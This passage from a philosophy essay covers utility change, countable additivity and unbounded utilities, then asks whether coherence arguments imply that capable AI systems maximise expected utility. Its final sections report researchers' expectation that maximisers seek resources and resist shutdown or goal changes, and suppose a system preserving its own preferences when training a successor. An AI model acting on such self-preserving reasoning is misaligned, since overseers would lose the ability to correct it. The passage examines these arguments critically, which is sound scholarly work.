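For less specific events, the utilities can change as well. When we split "on time" by route, it was worth 7 by road and 4.5 by air. If the customer learns that the road is closed, the utility of "on time" falls from 6 to 4.5. Learning that the parcel won't be early doesn't change it, because the relative probabilities of road and air stay the same. In general, learning E doesn't change the utility of A if A can only happen when E does. In an atomless algebra, every event has parts, so evidence about those parts can change the utility of any event unless all of its parts are equally good.

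Part of the change may also come from the scale. After the agent learns something, Bradley measures utility relative to the agent's new expectations, by subtracting the utility of what the agent has learned. On this scale, "on time" goes from 6 − 5 = 1 to 6 − 3.75 = 2.25. It is now better news because the customer expects less, but the difference between "on time" and "late" is still 6.

News that the customer is already sure of is worth nothing. Critics of Jeffrey used this to argue that once someone is certain they will take their favourite option, their preference for it turns into indifference. Jeffrey's answer, as Joyce describes it, is to distinguish the agent's utilities before the decision from those after it. Joyce accepts this but finds it incomplete, because someone who is sure of taking the best option may still think the second best would have been better than the third, although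 both now have a probability of zero. Joyce therefore defines utilities under the supposition that an act is performed, which the agent can suppose even when it is certain not to perform that act.

Learning does not reveal which part of a preference is belief, because picking out the part that evidence changes works equally well for every description of the agent. Under the customer's alternative probabilities, learning "not early" raises the probability of "on time" from 0.55 to about 0.79 and leaves the utilities of "on time" and "late" at 0.91 and −10. Again, only the probabilities of the finest outcomes change. The two descriptions agree about the customer's preferences both before and after the news.

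### Is wanting something a way of believing it good?

Demski suggests that part of what we call belief is a kind of caring. Some philosophers have proposed the reverse, that to want something is to believe it would be good. On a simple version of this view, each event A has a matching proposition G, "it would be good if A happened". The strength of a rational person's desire for A, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals their credence in G.

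Lewis argued in 1988, and again more simply in 1996, that this equality can't continue to hold as an agent learns. Suppose a customer is unsure both whether the parcel is early and whether that would be good, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25.

| | Before | After learning "early, or early would be good" |
|---|---|---|
| Early, and that is good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Early, and that is not good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
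| Not early, but early would be good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Not early, and early would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |

At first the customer's credence that early delivery would be good is 0.5, so the desire for it should also be 0.5. A well-informed friend then says that either the parcel is early or it would be good if it were. This excludes only the case in which the parcel is not early and early delivery would not be good. The customer's credence that early delivery would be good rises to 2/3, but the desire for it no longer matches that credence. It stays at 0.5 because both cases in which the parcel is early remain possible and equally likely.

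The numbers in the example don't matter. News of this kind always raises the credence in G, unless the person was already certain of the news or certain that G is false, and it never changes the utility of A. But the argument assumes that the finest outcomes keep their utilities when someone learns something. A critic could reject this assumption for news about what is good, since learning that something is valuable might change what a person wants.

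In a 1989 reply that kept that assumption, the philosopher Huw Price proposed that the desire for A should match the credence in G *given A*. In the example, this conditional credence is 0.25/0.5 = 1/2 before the friend speaks and (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 afterwards, so it equals the desire both times.

Price's formula is consistent, but it doesn't establish that desires are beliefs. Someone who only wants things to turn out well could give good outcomes a utility of 1 and all others a utility of 0. By the averaging rule, this person's utility for A is the probability of a good outcome given A, which has the same form as Price's formula. The numbers are therefore the same whether the customer's belief that early delivery is good amounts to wanting it, or the customer has a separate desire for what is good. To rule out the separate desire, a defender of Price's view would have to argue that nobody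 could have the belief and be indifferent to whether the parcel came early.

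## Do the requirements hold when there are infinitely many outcomes?

A delivery has three outcomes, but a coin that someone tosses until it lands heads has infinitely many, because the first head could come on any toss. Kolmogorov's additivity axiom mentions only two disjoint events. By applying it repeatedly we can add the probabilities of any finite number of disjoint events, but never of infinitely many. That takes a stronger axiom, countable additivity. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are disjoint, then

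P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

"Countable" means that we can number the events 1, 2, 3 and so on. With only finite additivity, an event's probability can be greater than the sum of the probabilities of its infinitely many parts.

### A fair lottery over the whole numbers

De Finetti rejected countable additivity as a general rule because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number. In a fair lottery, every ticket has the same probability. If that were 1/1,000, then 1,001 tickets would total more than one, and any other positive probability leads to the same problem. So each ticket must have probability zero. Finite additivity allows this, but under countable additivity the probability that some ticket wins would be the sum of all those zeros, which is zero, even though some ticket is certain to win.

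Howson (2024) describes de Finetti's objection to countable additivity in *Beyond finite additivity*. The axiom requires anyone who considers this lottery to give nearly all the probability to some finite set of tickets. De Finetti thought it strange that a purely formal axiom should impose such a lopsided opinion.

His lottery is open to a Dutch book, though, if we allow infinitely many bets. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example. God will choose one of infinitely many planets, and the angel Gabriel thinks each is equally likely. Satan numbers the planets and offers one bet on each. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses planet n and receives $1/2ⁿ otherwise. Gabriel likes every bet, because the chance of losing it is zero or infinitesimal. But if he takes them all and God chooses planet 3, he pays $2 on bet 3 and collects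 $1 − $1/8 = $0.875 from the others. Whichever planet God chooses, Gabriel loses more than $1.

One objection is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Satan could write them all into a single contract, but Gabriel could refuse it, as Schick's customer refused the whole book. The argument therefore needs the Package Principle to hold for infinitely many bets, and de Finetti thought that assuming this begged the question. He called credences coherent if no *finite* set of bets guarantees a loss. Gabriel passes this test because, for any finite set of bets, God might choose a planet that none of them is on.

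Arntzenius and his co-authors also give an example in which infinitely many good choices end badly. A man in purgatory can earn two days in heaven by first spending a day in hell. After each day in hell, he gets the same offer again. Each deal improves on what he already has, but if he accepts them all, he stays in hell forever. His credences can't be to blame, because he faces no uncertainty. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases and that reasonable credences need not be countably additive.

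### When every answer points the same way

The mathematician Lester Dubins found a problem for de Finetti's lottery that doesn't need infinitely many bets. Suppose a screen is about to show a whole number, which comes from either the lottery or the coin, with probability 1/2 each. The coin gives n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. If the screen shows 7, the probability that the number came from the lottery drops to zero, because the coin had a 1/128 chance of producing 7 and the lottery had zero chance. The same is true of every other number.

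With finitely many answers, this couldn't happen. The probability of an event would be the average of its probabilities given each answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, and an average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged. Here the event has probability 1/2, but its probability given each answer is 0. The averaging fails because the probability of seeing n is half of 1/2ⁿ, so the weights total only 1/2. The remaining probability is assigned to "some number or other" but not to any particular number. Mathematicians call such credences non-conglomerable.

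Someone with these credences will pay $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if the number came from the lottery. Once the screen lights up, they will think the bet worthless and sell it for a cent. They lose $0.49 in only two trades, whatever the number is. This seems a better reason for countable additivity than Satan's bets, because it doesn't rely on the Package Principle for infinitely many bets.

De Finetti replied that such results seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. He also described a way to bet well, for example by guessing "coin" if the number is 10 or less and "lottery" if it is higher. Before the number is known, this rule has a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 1/1,024), or about 0.9995, of being right, compared with 1/2 for always guessing "coin". But a person who follows the rule and sees 5,000 has to guess "lottery" while giving it a probability of zero. Howson accepts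 that the betting rule is sound but thinks it does not remove the inconsistency in the credences.

Howson's own remedy is a rule weaker than countable additivity. It requires that if each statement in a countable list has probability one, then the statement that they are all true also has probability one. In de Finetti's lottery, "ticket 1 does not win", "ticket 2 does not win" and so on each have probability one, but they can't all be true, so the rule excludes the lottery and Dubins's example with it. Howson is confident of this rule because certainty should carry over from premises to conclusions. He leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity as well.

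Neither rule extends to uncountable collections of outcomes. A dart that lands at random on a line has zero probability of hitting any given point, yet it hits one. So it can't always be a mistake to give every outcome zero probability. Howson answers that people measure only intervals, not exact points, and that a line divides into at most countably many intervals.

### Adding value in any order

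The Jeffrey–Bolker theory excludes de Finetti's lottery because its averaging axiom rules out possible events with probability zero. Its continuity axiom also makes P and V countably additive. Suppose A₁, A₂, … shrink towards the impossible event, and B is disjoint from all of them. Then "B or Aₙ" shrinks to B, so its utility must approach U(B). By the averaging formula, this happens only if V(Aₙ) − U(B)P(Aₙ) approaches zero. The same must hold for another such event C with a different utility, so P(Aₙ) and V(Aₙ) must each approach zero, which is equivalent to countable additivity of P and V.

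For V, countable additivity means that the value measure of "A₁ or A₂ or …" is V(A₁) + V(A₂) + …. Listing the parts in a different order doesn't change the event, so it must not change the sum. A sum has this property exactly when the absolute values of its terms have a finite total.

Consider three games that depend on when the coin first lands heads. In each, the first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ.

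| First head | P | V if U = 1.5ⁿ | V if U = 2ⁿ | V if U = ±2ⁿ/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 0.5625 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 0.4219 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 0.3164 | 1 | −1/4 |
| All tosses | 1 | 3 | no finite total | depends on the order |

If the utilities are 1.5ⁿ, each V is three-quarters of the one before, so the total is 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 3. The utilities have no upper limit, but the probabilities shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

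**Utility 2ⁿ.** This is the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. Every possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. Bernoulli's prizes were sums of money, and if utility is the square root of the dollars won, prizes of $2ⁿ have an expected utility of about 2.41. But with prizes of $4ⁿ, the sum again grows without limit. Calling the value "infinite" doesn't help much either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version that pays one unit more in every case should be better, but it has the same infinite expectation.

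**Utility 2ⁿ/n, positive on odd tosses and negative on even ones.** The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced this game, the Pasadena game, in 2004. In the order of the tosses, the sum is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, about 0.693. Now take one gain followed by two losses each time:

(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + … = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Each term on the right is half of the corresponding term in the first sum, so the total is now about 0.347, even though the prizes and their probabilities haven't changed. Other orders can give any total, so the value of the game depends on the order in which we list its outcomes.

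Without countable additivity, the link between value and averages is even weaker. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane consider a quantity with no upper limit, such as the number of tosses until a fair coin lands heads. Its expected value is 2, but a person could set a price of 5 for it and still be coherent by de Finetti's standard.

### A lottery that is better than itself

It might seem that a more flexible kind of number could measure these games. The researcher Paul Christiano, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives a proof that doesn't mention numerical utilities. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which may have infinitely many prizes, and it uses three premises:

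- **Antisymmetry:** nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is a baseline x₀ and an endless sequence of prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which each is more than twice as good as the last. That is, an even chance of the next prize or the baseline is always better than the current prize for certain, and an even chance of x₁ or x₀ is better than x₀.
- **Dominance:** replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

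One lottery gives x₀ with probability 1/2, x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. A second lottery has the same probabilities but replaces each outcome with a better one.

| Probability | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x₀ | even chance of x₀ or x₁ |
| 1/4 | x₁ | even chance of x₀ or x₂ |
| 1/8 | x₂ | even chance of x₀ or x₃ |
| … | … | … |

By the second premise, every replacement is better than the original prize, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new lottery gives x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8, and the baseline with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, all as before. The two lotteries are the same, so the lottery is better than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

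A reader of the post objected that the proof rearranges an infinite series, which is unsafe unless the series converges. But the proof rearranges only probabilities, which are never negative and add up to one, so their order doesn't affect the sum.

When prizes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, Christiano needs only a much weaker form of dominance. Suppose the coin game has utilities of 4, −16, 64, −256, …, so that the values of V are 2, −4, 8, −16, 32, …. If we group the tosses as "1 or 2", "3 or 4", …, the groups have V of −2, −8, …. Every group is worse than a utility of 0, so the game should be too. If we instead leave toss 1 alone and group the rest as "2 or 3", "4 or 5", …, the groups have V of 2, 4, 16, …. Every group is now better than 0, so the game should be better than 0. To keep such preferences, a person has to deny that a gamble is bad when all its parts are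 bad.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, explain how these preferences lead to bad choices. They extend Savage's sure-thing principle to countably infinite partitions. Under the extended principle, B is at least as good as A overall if it is at least as good given each member of the partition, and strictly better if it is also strictly better given some member with positive probability.

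Their character Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone across town offers her $100 plus a ticket to a second St. Petersburg game, played with a different coin, in exchange for hers. The ride costs only $50, so Lin goes. On arrival she learns that the second coin first landed heads on its fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, so she would have been better off staying at home.

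This is the kind of loss the cautious agent faced in the Allais example. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts Savage's principle because of such losses should also accept the infinite version, since ordinary learning isn't limited to a finite list of possible answers. They also distinguish Lin, who had a best plan, from people in puzzles where every plan is worse than some other plan. The man in purgatory, for example, has no best plan, because however many deals he accepts, he would do better to accept one more.

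Their principle doesn't require real-valued, bounded utilities. Someone might prefer any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed visit to the park, and use the chance of the park only to break ties. The aquarium is then infinitely better than the park, but there is no endless sequence of doublings. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) represents such preferences with ordered lists of bounded numbers, compared entry by entry, as words are compared letter by letter in a dictionary.

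### Why Jeffrey and Bolker can allow unbounded utility

Despite these results, utility can be unbounded in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, and the uniqueness of P depended on this. Broome explains that to construct a St. Petersburg game, someone must assign probabilities of their choosing to prizes, but events in this theory keep the probabilities they already have.

In the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the agent whose utilities are 1.5ⁿ also has to rank a lottery that gives outcome n a probability of ½ × (2/3)ⁿ. These probabilities total one, but each outcome contributes exactly ½ to the expected utility, so the sum isn't finite. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent doesn't have to rank this lottery, because it would need later outcomes to be far likelier, relative to earlier ones, than the agent thinks they are. The agent could make events narrower, for example by adding "and the pointer on the dial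 stops in the first half", but that only lowers their probabilities. Since the whole game has a V of 3, any event worth 300 or more has a probability of at most 3/300, or 1%.

The averaging axiom itself excludes infinite values. If an event had infinite utility, joining it to an event of finite utility would leave the utility infinite, but the axiom requires the combination to be strictly worse than the first event.

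This solution requires anyone with unbounded utility to think extreme outcomes unlikely enough for the sum that gives V to converge. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility is about to begin. Each possible toss then adds a millionth of a unit to V, and because there are infinitely many possible tosses, the total isn't finite and the theory can't represent this person.

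Some readers of Christiano's post favour such a restriction, which they call a "leverage penalty". But it is hard to see why the evidence should always support it. If probabilities ought to depend on evidence alone, as Jaynes held, a person shouldn't lower them just because the stakes are high. Christiano thinks a realistic agent with unbounded utility should give some probability to a St. Petersburg situation. He says that, given his own uncertainty about how many happy people there could be, the expected number already seems to diverge.

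### What to give up

Bounding utility solves all these problems. If no utility is further than M from zero, the absolute values of V sum to at most M, whatever the probabilities are. Christiano considers this by far the easiest solution. But it restricts what a person may want. Suppose the utility of living n thousand years is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Someone with 20,000 years to live would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of immediate death even in exchange for living forever, because all the years after the first 20,000 add less than a millionth to the utility.

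Russell and Isaacs find the opposite attitude reasonable too. In a case they quote, Methuselah says he prefers any chance above zero of living longer, however small, to a certain dollar, if it offers enough extra years. This preference exposes him to losses like Lin's, and they admit they are "not sure what to think".

A second option is to restrict the gambles a person has to rank. The strictest version allows only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano objects that if a child may one day face infinitely many different decisions, the parents' choice of how to raise the child already has infinitely many possible results. A weaker restriction also admits infinite gambles whose expected utilities converge. A contributor to the forum discussion *Utility need not be bounded* claims to have revised Savage's axioms along these lines. This works for someone whose expected utilities converge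 under their actual uncertainty, such as the agent with utilities of 1.5ⁿ, and they don't have to give up anything they want, but it offers no guidance to someone whose expected utilities already diverge.

The remaining option is to weaken the axioms. A person could treat all infinitely good prospects as incomparable, but then no act is better than any other if every available act has some tiny chance of leading to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more selective rules. The philosopher Mark Colyvan compares two games toss by toss and averages the differences, so a Pasadena game that pays one unit more in every case is better than the original by exactly one unit. Easwaran values the Pasadena game at about 0.693, because the average winnings over many plays will very probably be close to that figure.

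Colyvan's rule doesn't rank Lin's two tickets, because they depend on different coins. We would have to average the differences over every pair of results, and that sum again depends on the order of its terms. So the rule leaves some pairs of gambles unranked, which is less of a problem for someone who already doubts that rational preferences must be complete.

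## Would a capable AI agent have to satisfy these requirements?

So far the question has been what a rational agent should believe and prefer. Some AI safety researchers use the same arguments to *predict* how a very capable AI system would behave, even if nobody designs it to follow expected utility theory. They reason as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
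2. A sufficiently capable AI system won't choose dominated strategies.
3. Such a system will therefore act as if it maximised expected utility.

If the argument works, it yields additive probabilities, averaging and complete preferences. The conclusion is only about behaviour, so the system doesn't have to calculate expected utilities. The conclusion matters to these researchers because they expect maximisers to seek resources and to resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

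### Taxis, livers and apples

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a talk on the same ideas, gives the example of a chess program that also has to play checkers, and so needs a way to weigh one game against the other. A system whose preferences fit no utility function would waste resources, like the traveller with circular preferences about holidays. In Omohundro's version of that loop, the destinations are San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose, and the traveller wastes time in taxis. On this argument, an AI system could find such a loop in its own software and remove it.

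*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from similar cases. A hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant instead of ten such machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved 30. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to act as if he put a single price on a life, even if he would never state one.

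The same reasoning applies when an agent cares about several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her.

These examples involve no uncertainty, so they support a requirement of consistent trade-offs, but not of additive probability or averaging. The fixed prices are also a simplification, since a tent can be worth more to someone who already has the poles.

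Yudkowsky uses a coin flip to introduce uncertainty. Suppose an agent values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by a weight and adding the results. If it gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7, it will trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the weights instead total 0.9, it will refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

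This argument is simpler than the Dutch book because it needs only one trade and no Package Principle. But it supports the requirement that weights sum to one only for agents that already value a bet by multiplying each outcome's utility by a weight and adding the results. It also doesn't rule out the Choquet method for Ellsberg's urn, where the weights within any one bet sum to one even though the underlying measure isn't additive.

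To argue for averaging itself, Yudkowsky uses the Allais choices and a money pump like the one described earlier. An agent can escape that pump by sticking to a plan. He calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. As far as he understands, the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### What the theorems assume

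*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. The table lists the results that people usually cite for it.

| Result | What it establishes | Is it about dominated strategies? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Jeffrey–Bolker | Preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation | No | Averaging, for agents that satisfy the axioms |
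| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | No | Additive probability |
| Dutch book results | Credences that violate the probability axioms allow a sure loss | Yes, but they don't constrain preferences | Additive probability |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences | Additive probability and averaging, for agents with such preferences |

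The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise, and the example of the walker with the umbrella illustrates it. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 on a dry day. A third option, wearing a leaky raincoat, is worth 2 in the rain and 6 on a dry day. Neither of the other acts dominates the raincoat, because the umbrella is worse on a dry day and going without is worse in the rain. But the walker could toss a fair coin to choose between those two acts, which is worth 2.5 on average in the rain and 7.5 on a dry day. The coin toss is therefore better than the raincoat in either weather.

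No probability of rain makes the raincoat the best choice. It beats the umbrella only if the probability is below 1/4, and it beats going without only if the probability is above 2/3. The theorem guarantees that this failure and being dominated always go together. If nothing dominates an act, not even a random mixture, then some probability makes that act the best choice.

This is a good argument for weighing unknown states by a probability. But the example assumes that every act has a utility in every kind of weather, and that the coin toss's utility in each is an average. The theorem extends averaging from known chances to unknown ones. It can't give utilities to an agent that is unable to compare some of its options.

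Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's argument. Omohundro assumed that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles must be able to rank all its options in a single order. But an agent with no view about how some pairs of options compare can avoid cycles without having such a ranking.

### The egg and the wedding album

An agent may have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses one of two options when it has to. It can lack a preference between them because it is indifferent or because its preferences are incomplete. Thornley distinguishes these cases by making one of the options slightly better. An indifferent agent will then prefer that option, but an agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference.

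If an agent has no preference between two identical pots of money, but prefers the first once a dollar is added to it, then the agent was indifferent between them. An agent might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. The agent then has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, which the completeness axiom forbids.

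In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and knows what the trader will offer.

- **Keep A.** The agent has the egg and the dollar.
- **Swap A for B.** The trader then makes a second offer.
  - **Keep B.** The agent has the album.
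  - **Swap B for A−.** The agent has the egg but has lost the dollar.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if the agent makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step has a 1/4 chance of making both swaps.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps, whereas the cautious agent in the Allais example strictly preferred to make each trade. The agent here can avoid the loss by following a rule that Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option after turning down one it strictly prefers. Once it has given up A, it won't take A−. An agent that tosses a coin at the first step and then follows the rule ends up with A half the time and B half the time.

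The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent choose an option it likes less. Thornley proves that this never happens if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the trades in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent prefers A to C, has given up A, and now has to choose between C and D. The rule forbids C, so the agent has to take D. If it preferred C to D, then by transitivity it would also prefer A to D. It would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, and kept A.

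### Replies to Thornley

In his book on money pumps, Gustafsson defends Chang's pump as an argument about rationality. His principle of decision-tree separability, which he used against resolute choice, would also rule out Thornley's rule. At the second step the agent can no longer get A, so by that principle A shouldn't affect whether it may swap B for A−. An agent that started with B would be permitted to make that swap, so this agent is too, and it can therefore follow a dominated strategy without being irrational.

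Someone who accepts separability as a principle of rationality has a reason to accept completeness. But the argument about AI depends on predicting how capable systems will behave, and an AI system can easily keep a record of what it has turned down. I don't see why a capable system would follow separability when doing so exposes it to losses that its memory could prevent. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

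A different reply is that Thornley's rule in effect changes the agent's preferences. After giving up A, the agent always chooses B over A−, just as if it preferred B. Its choices in this sequence match those of an agent with utilities of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for A−. If it had kept A, its choices would have matched different utilities. On this view, an agent with gaps in its preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random and then maximised it.

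That is right about this sequence of trades, but it doesn't apply to the next one. If the agent starts a new day with B and no history, it may well swap B for A−, which an agent with a lasting preference for B would refuse. An observer who attributed a fixed utility function to it would make mistakes. How much this matters depends on how often past choices restrict new ones. An agent that repeatedly meets the same options and never forgets will look increasingly like one with complete preferences.

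The researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, positive if it would pay to switch and negative if it would have to receive money. Suppose also that no trader can profit by taking the agent through a series of switches that ends in the world where it started. If the agent would pay $2 to go from the first world to the second and $3 to go from the second to the third, it must demand at least $5 to go back to the first. If it demanded only $4, the trader would make $1 each time around.

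This is a real theorem based on avoiding sure losses, but it rules out circular preferences, which is less than the first premise claims. Shah acknowledges that he builds completeness in by giving the agent a price for every switch. Even so, the theorem allows something like a gap in the agent's preferences. An agent that demands $100 to swap the egg for the album and $100 to swap back never loses money by doing both, and adding a dollar to either item doesn't persuade it to swap.

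Shah and Thornley agree that agents with complete and transitive preferences that avoid dominated choices act as expected utility maximisers. They disagree about whether earlier writers made a mistake by leaving out "complete". Shah thinks we can't expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every assumption. But completeness is the assumption in dispute, and an agent can avoid dominated choices without having complete preferences.

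### Would capability remove the losses?

The second premise is that a capable agent will avoid dominated choices. Bales (2023) sets out the case for it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. Developers work hard to make systems competent, the market favours the more competent ones, and AI will increasingly help with the work. Accepting sure losses is a kind of incompetence, so this effort should remove it.

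Bales doubts that satisfying the axioms would be worth the effort. An agent with circular preferences loses nothing unless someone, or some series of events, leads it through the full cycle of choices. A trader who wants to do this has to know the agent's preferences and be able to supply the goods. A trader who fails can still use fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, all of which work even against agents with perfectly coherent preferences. The agent's time might therefore be better spent learning about the stock market than satisfying the axioms.

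Company boards are an example of how little the losses can matter. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide this way despite fierce competition between companies, so Bales infers that such cycles either do little harm in practice or come with advantages that outweigh the harm. The comparison with AI systems is suggestive at best, because a board consists of people with different aims and an AI system may not have conflicting aims.

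He also questions Omohundro's idea that a system would repair itself. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is training its successor. To make the successor coherent, it has to change one of these preferences, for instance by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system considers a worse outcome because it prefers C to A. A system with circular preferences may therefore have a reason not to remove them.

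There is also the cost of computation. Acting exactly as an expected utility maximiser is intractable when the description of the world is detailed. An agent can use a coarser description, but then it misses some of the differences that matter to it. More intelligent agents tend to make finer distinctions, and so have more preferences to keep consistent. Bales notes evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. (Whether larger language models are more coherent than smaller ones is an empirical question, which the next section takes up.)

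Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that humans couldn't see the mistakes a much more intelligent system would still make, so if we can't find any circular pattern in its choices, we may as well treat it as coherent.

That is a reasonable default for trades that humans could set up. It is less informative about choices nobody is trying to exploit, and it doesn't rule out preferential gaps, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule never cycles between options either. Bales makes a similar but weaker claim, that the pressure to avoid losses will push AI systems towards expected utility, mostly in situations they meet often and especially where someone might exploit them. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* likewise describes coherence as a force rather than a guarantee.

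### A penny for any reduction in risk

An agent could avoid every sure loss and still violate continuity, because nobody has found a money pump for that axiom. Bales describes the closest thing to one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept even the smallest risk of C for a chance of A. Suppose also that A is still better than B after the agent has paid a penny.

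The agent will then pay the penny to replace a 10% risk of C with A for certain. It will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or one in a billion. Each payment removes some risk of C, so the agent hasn't suffered a sure loss, even if the spending looks extravagant.

Bales thinks a capable AI system could plausibly have such preferences. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler could try to exploit it by promising an infinite benefit for £100. But the system could consider whether the swindler is telling the truth and whether the £100 would do more for its infinite goals elsewhere, and would probably decline.

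If only continuity fails, most of the theory still holds. The agent can still have additive probabilities, and it can still average utilities by using ordered lists of them, like the ones for the aquarium and the park. But it can no longer represent the value of each prospect with a single number.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah argued in 2018 that even if both premises were true, we could infer almost nothing from the conclusion about what an AI system will do, because *every* pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function.

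Any agent's behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. If the function assigns 1 to each action the agent takes in the circumstances in which it takes it, and 0 to any other action, the agent gets the highest possible utility at every moment. This is true even of a robot whose motors twitch at random.

It also works for agents that seem to have fallen for a money pump. In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. If an apple has the same utility at all times, the agent has wasted three pence. But the agent may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and think the sequence worth the money. AI Impacts compares this to a traveller who pays to fly out and pays again to fly home. The traveller wanted the trip, so the airline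 hasn't exploited them.

These constructions use utilities for whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Since the agent can assign any utility to any history, no actual sequence of choices can show that it is incoherent. The constructions also involve no uncertainty, so an observer who fits a utility function this way learns nothing about whether the agent's probabilities are additive or whether it values gambles by their average utility.

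*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals. One way to connect the two is to restrict what utilities can depend on. If they depend only on the final state of the world, the agent with the apple has wasted its money. But this restriction is too strict for people, who care about journeys, promises and how things came about, and perhaps for some AI systems.

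A defender can say that training will impose something like the restriction. If developers reward a system for later results, they will penalise strategies that go in circles, and training will remove a preference for circular trades. I think this is a good argument, and a better one than the appeal to exploitation. But it relies on facts about how developers train AI systems, which coherence theorems don't provide. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect AI systems to have goals, but that these reasons don't come from coherence.

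Bales likewise argues that predicting a system's behavior requires limiting the utility functions it might have, for instance to simple ones. A system that gets one unit of utility for each game of chess it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many, might well want more resources and want to keep running. But that prediction comes mostly from the utility function we assumed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices could thwart, and the twitching robot may have no such preferences.

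### An agent that ignores how long it will run

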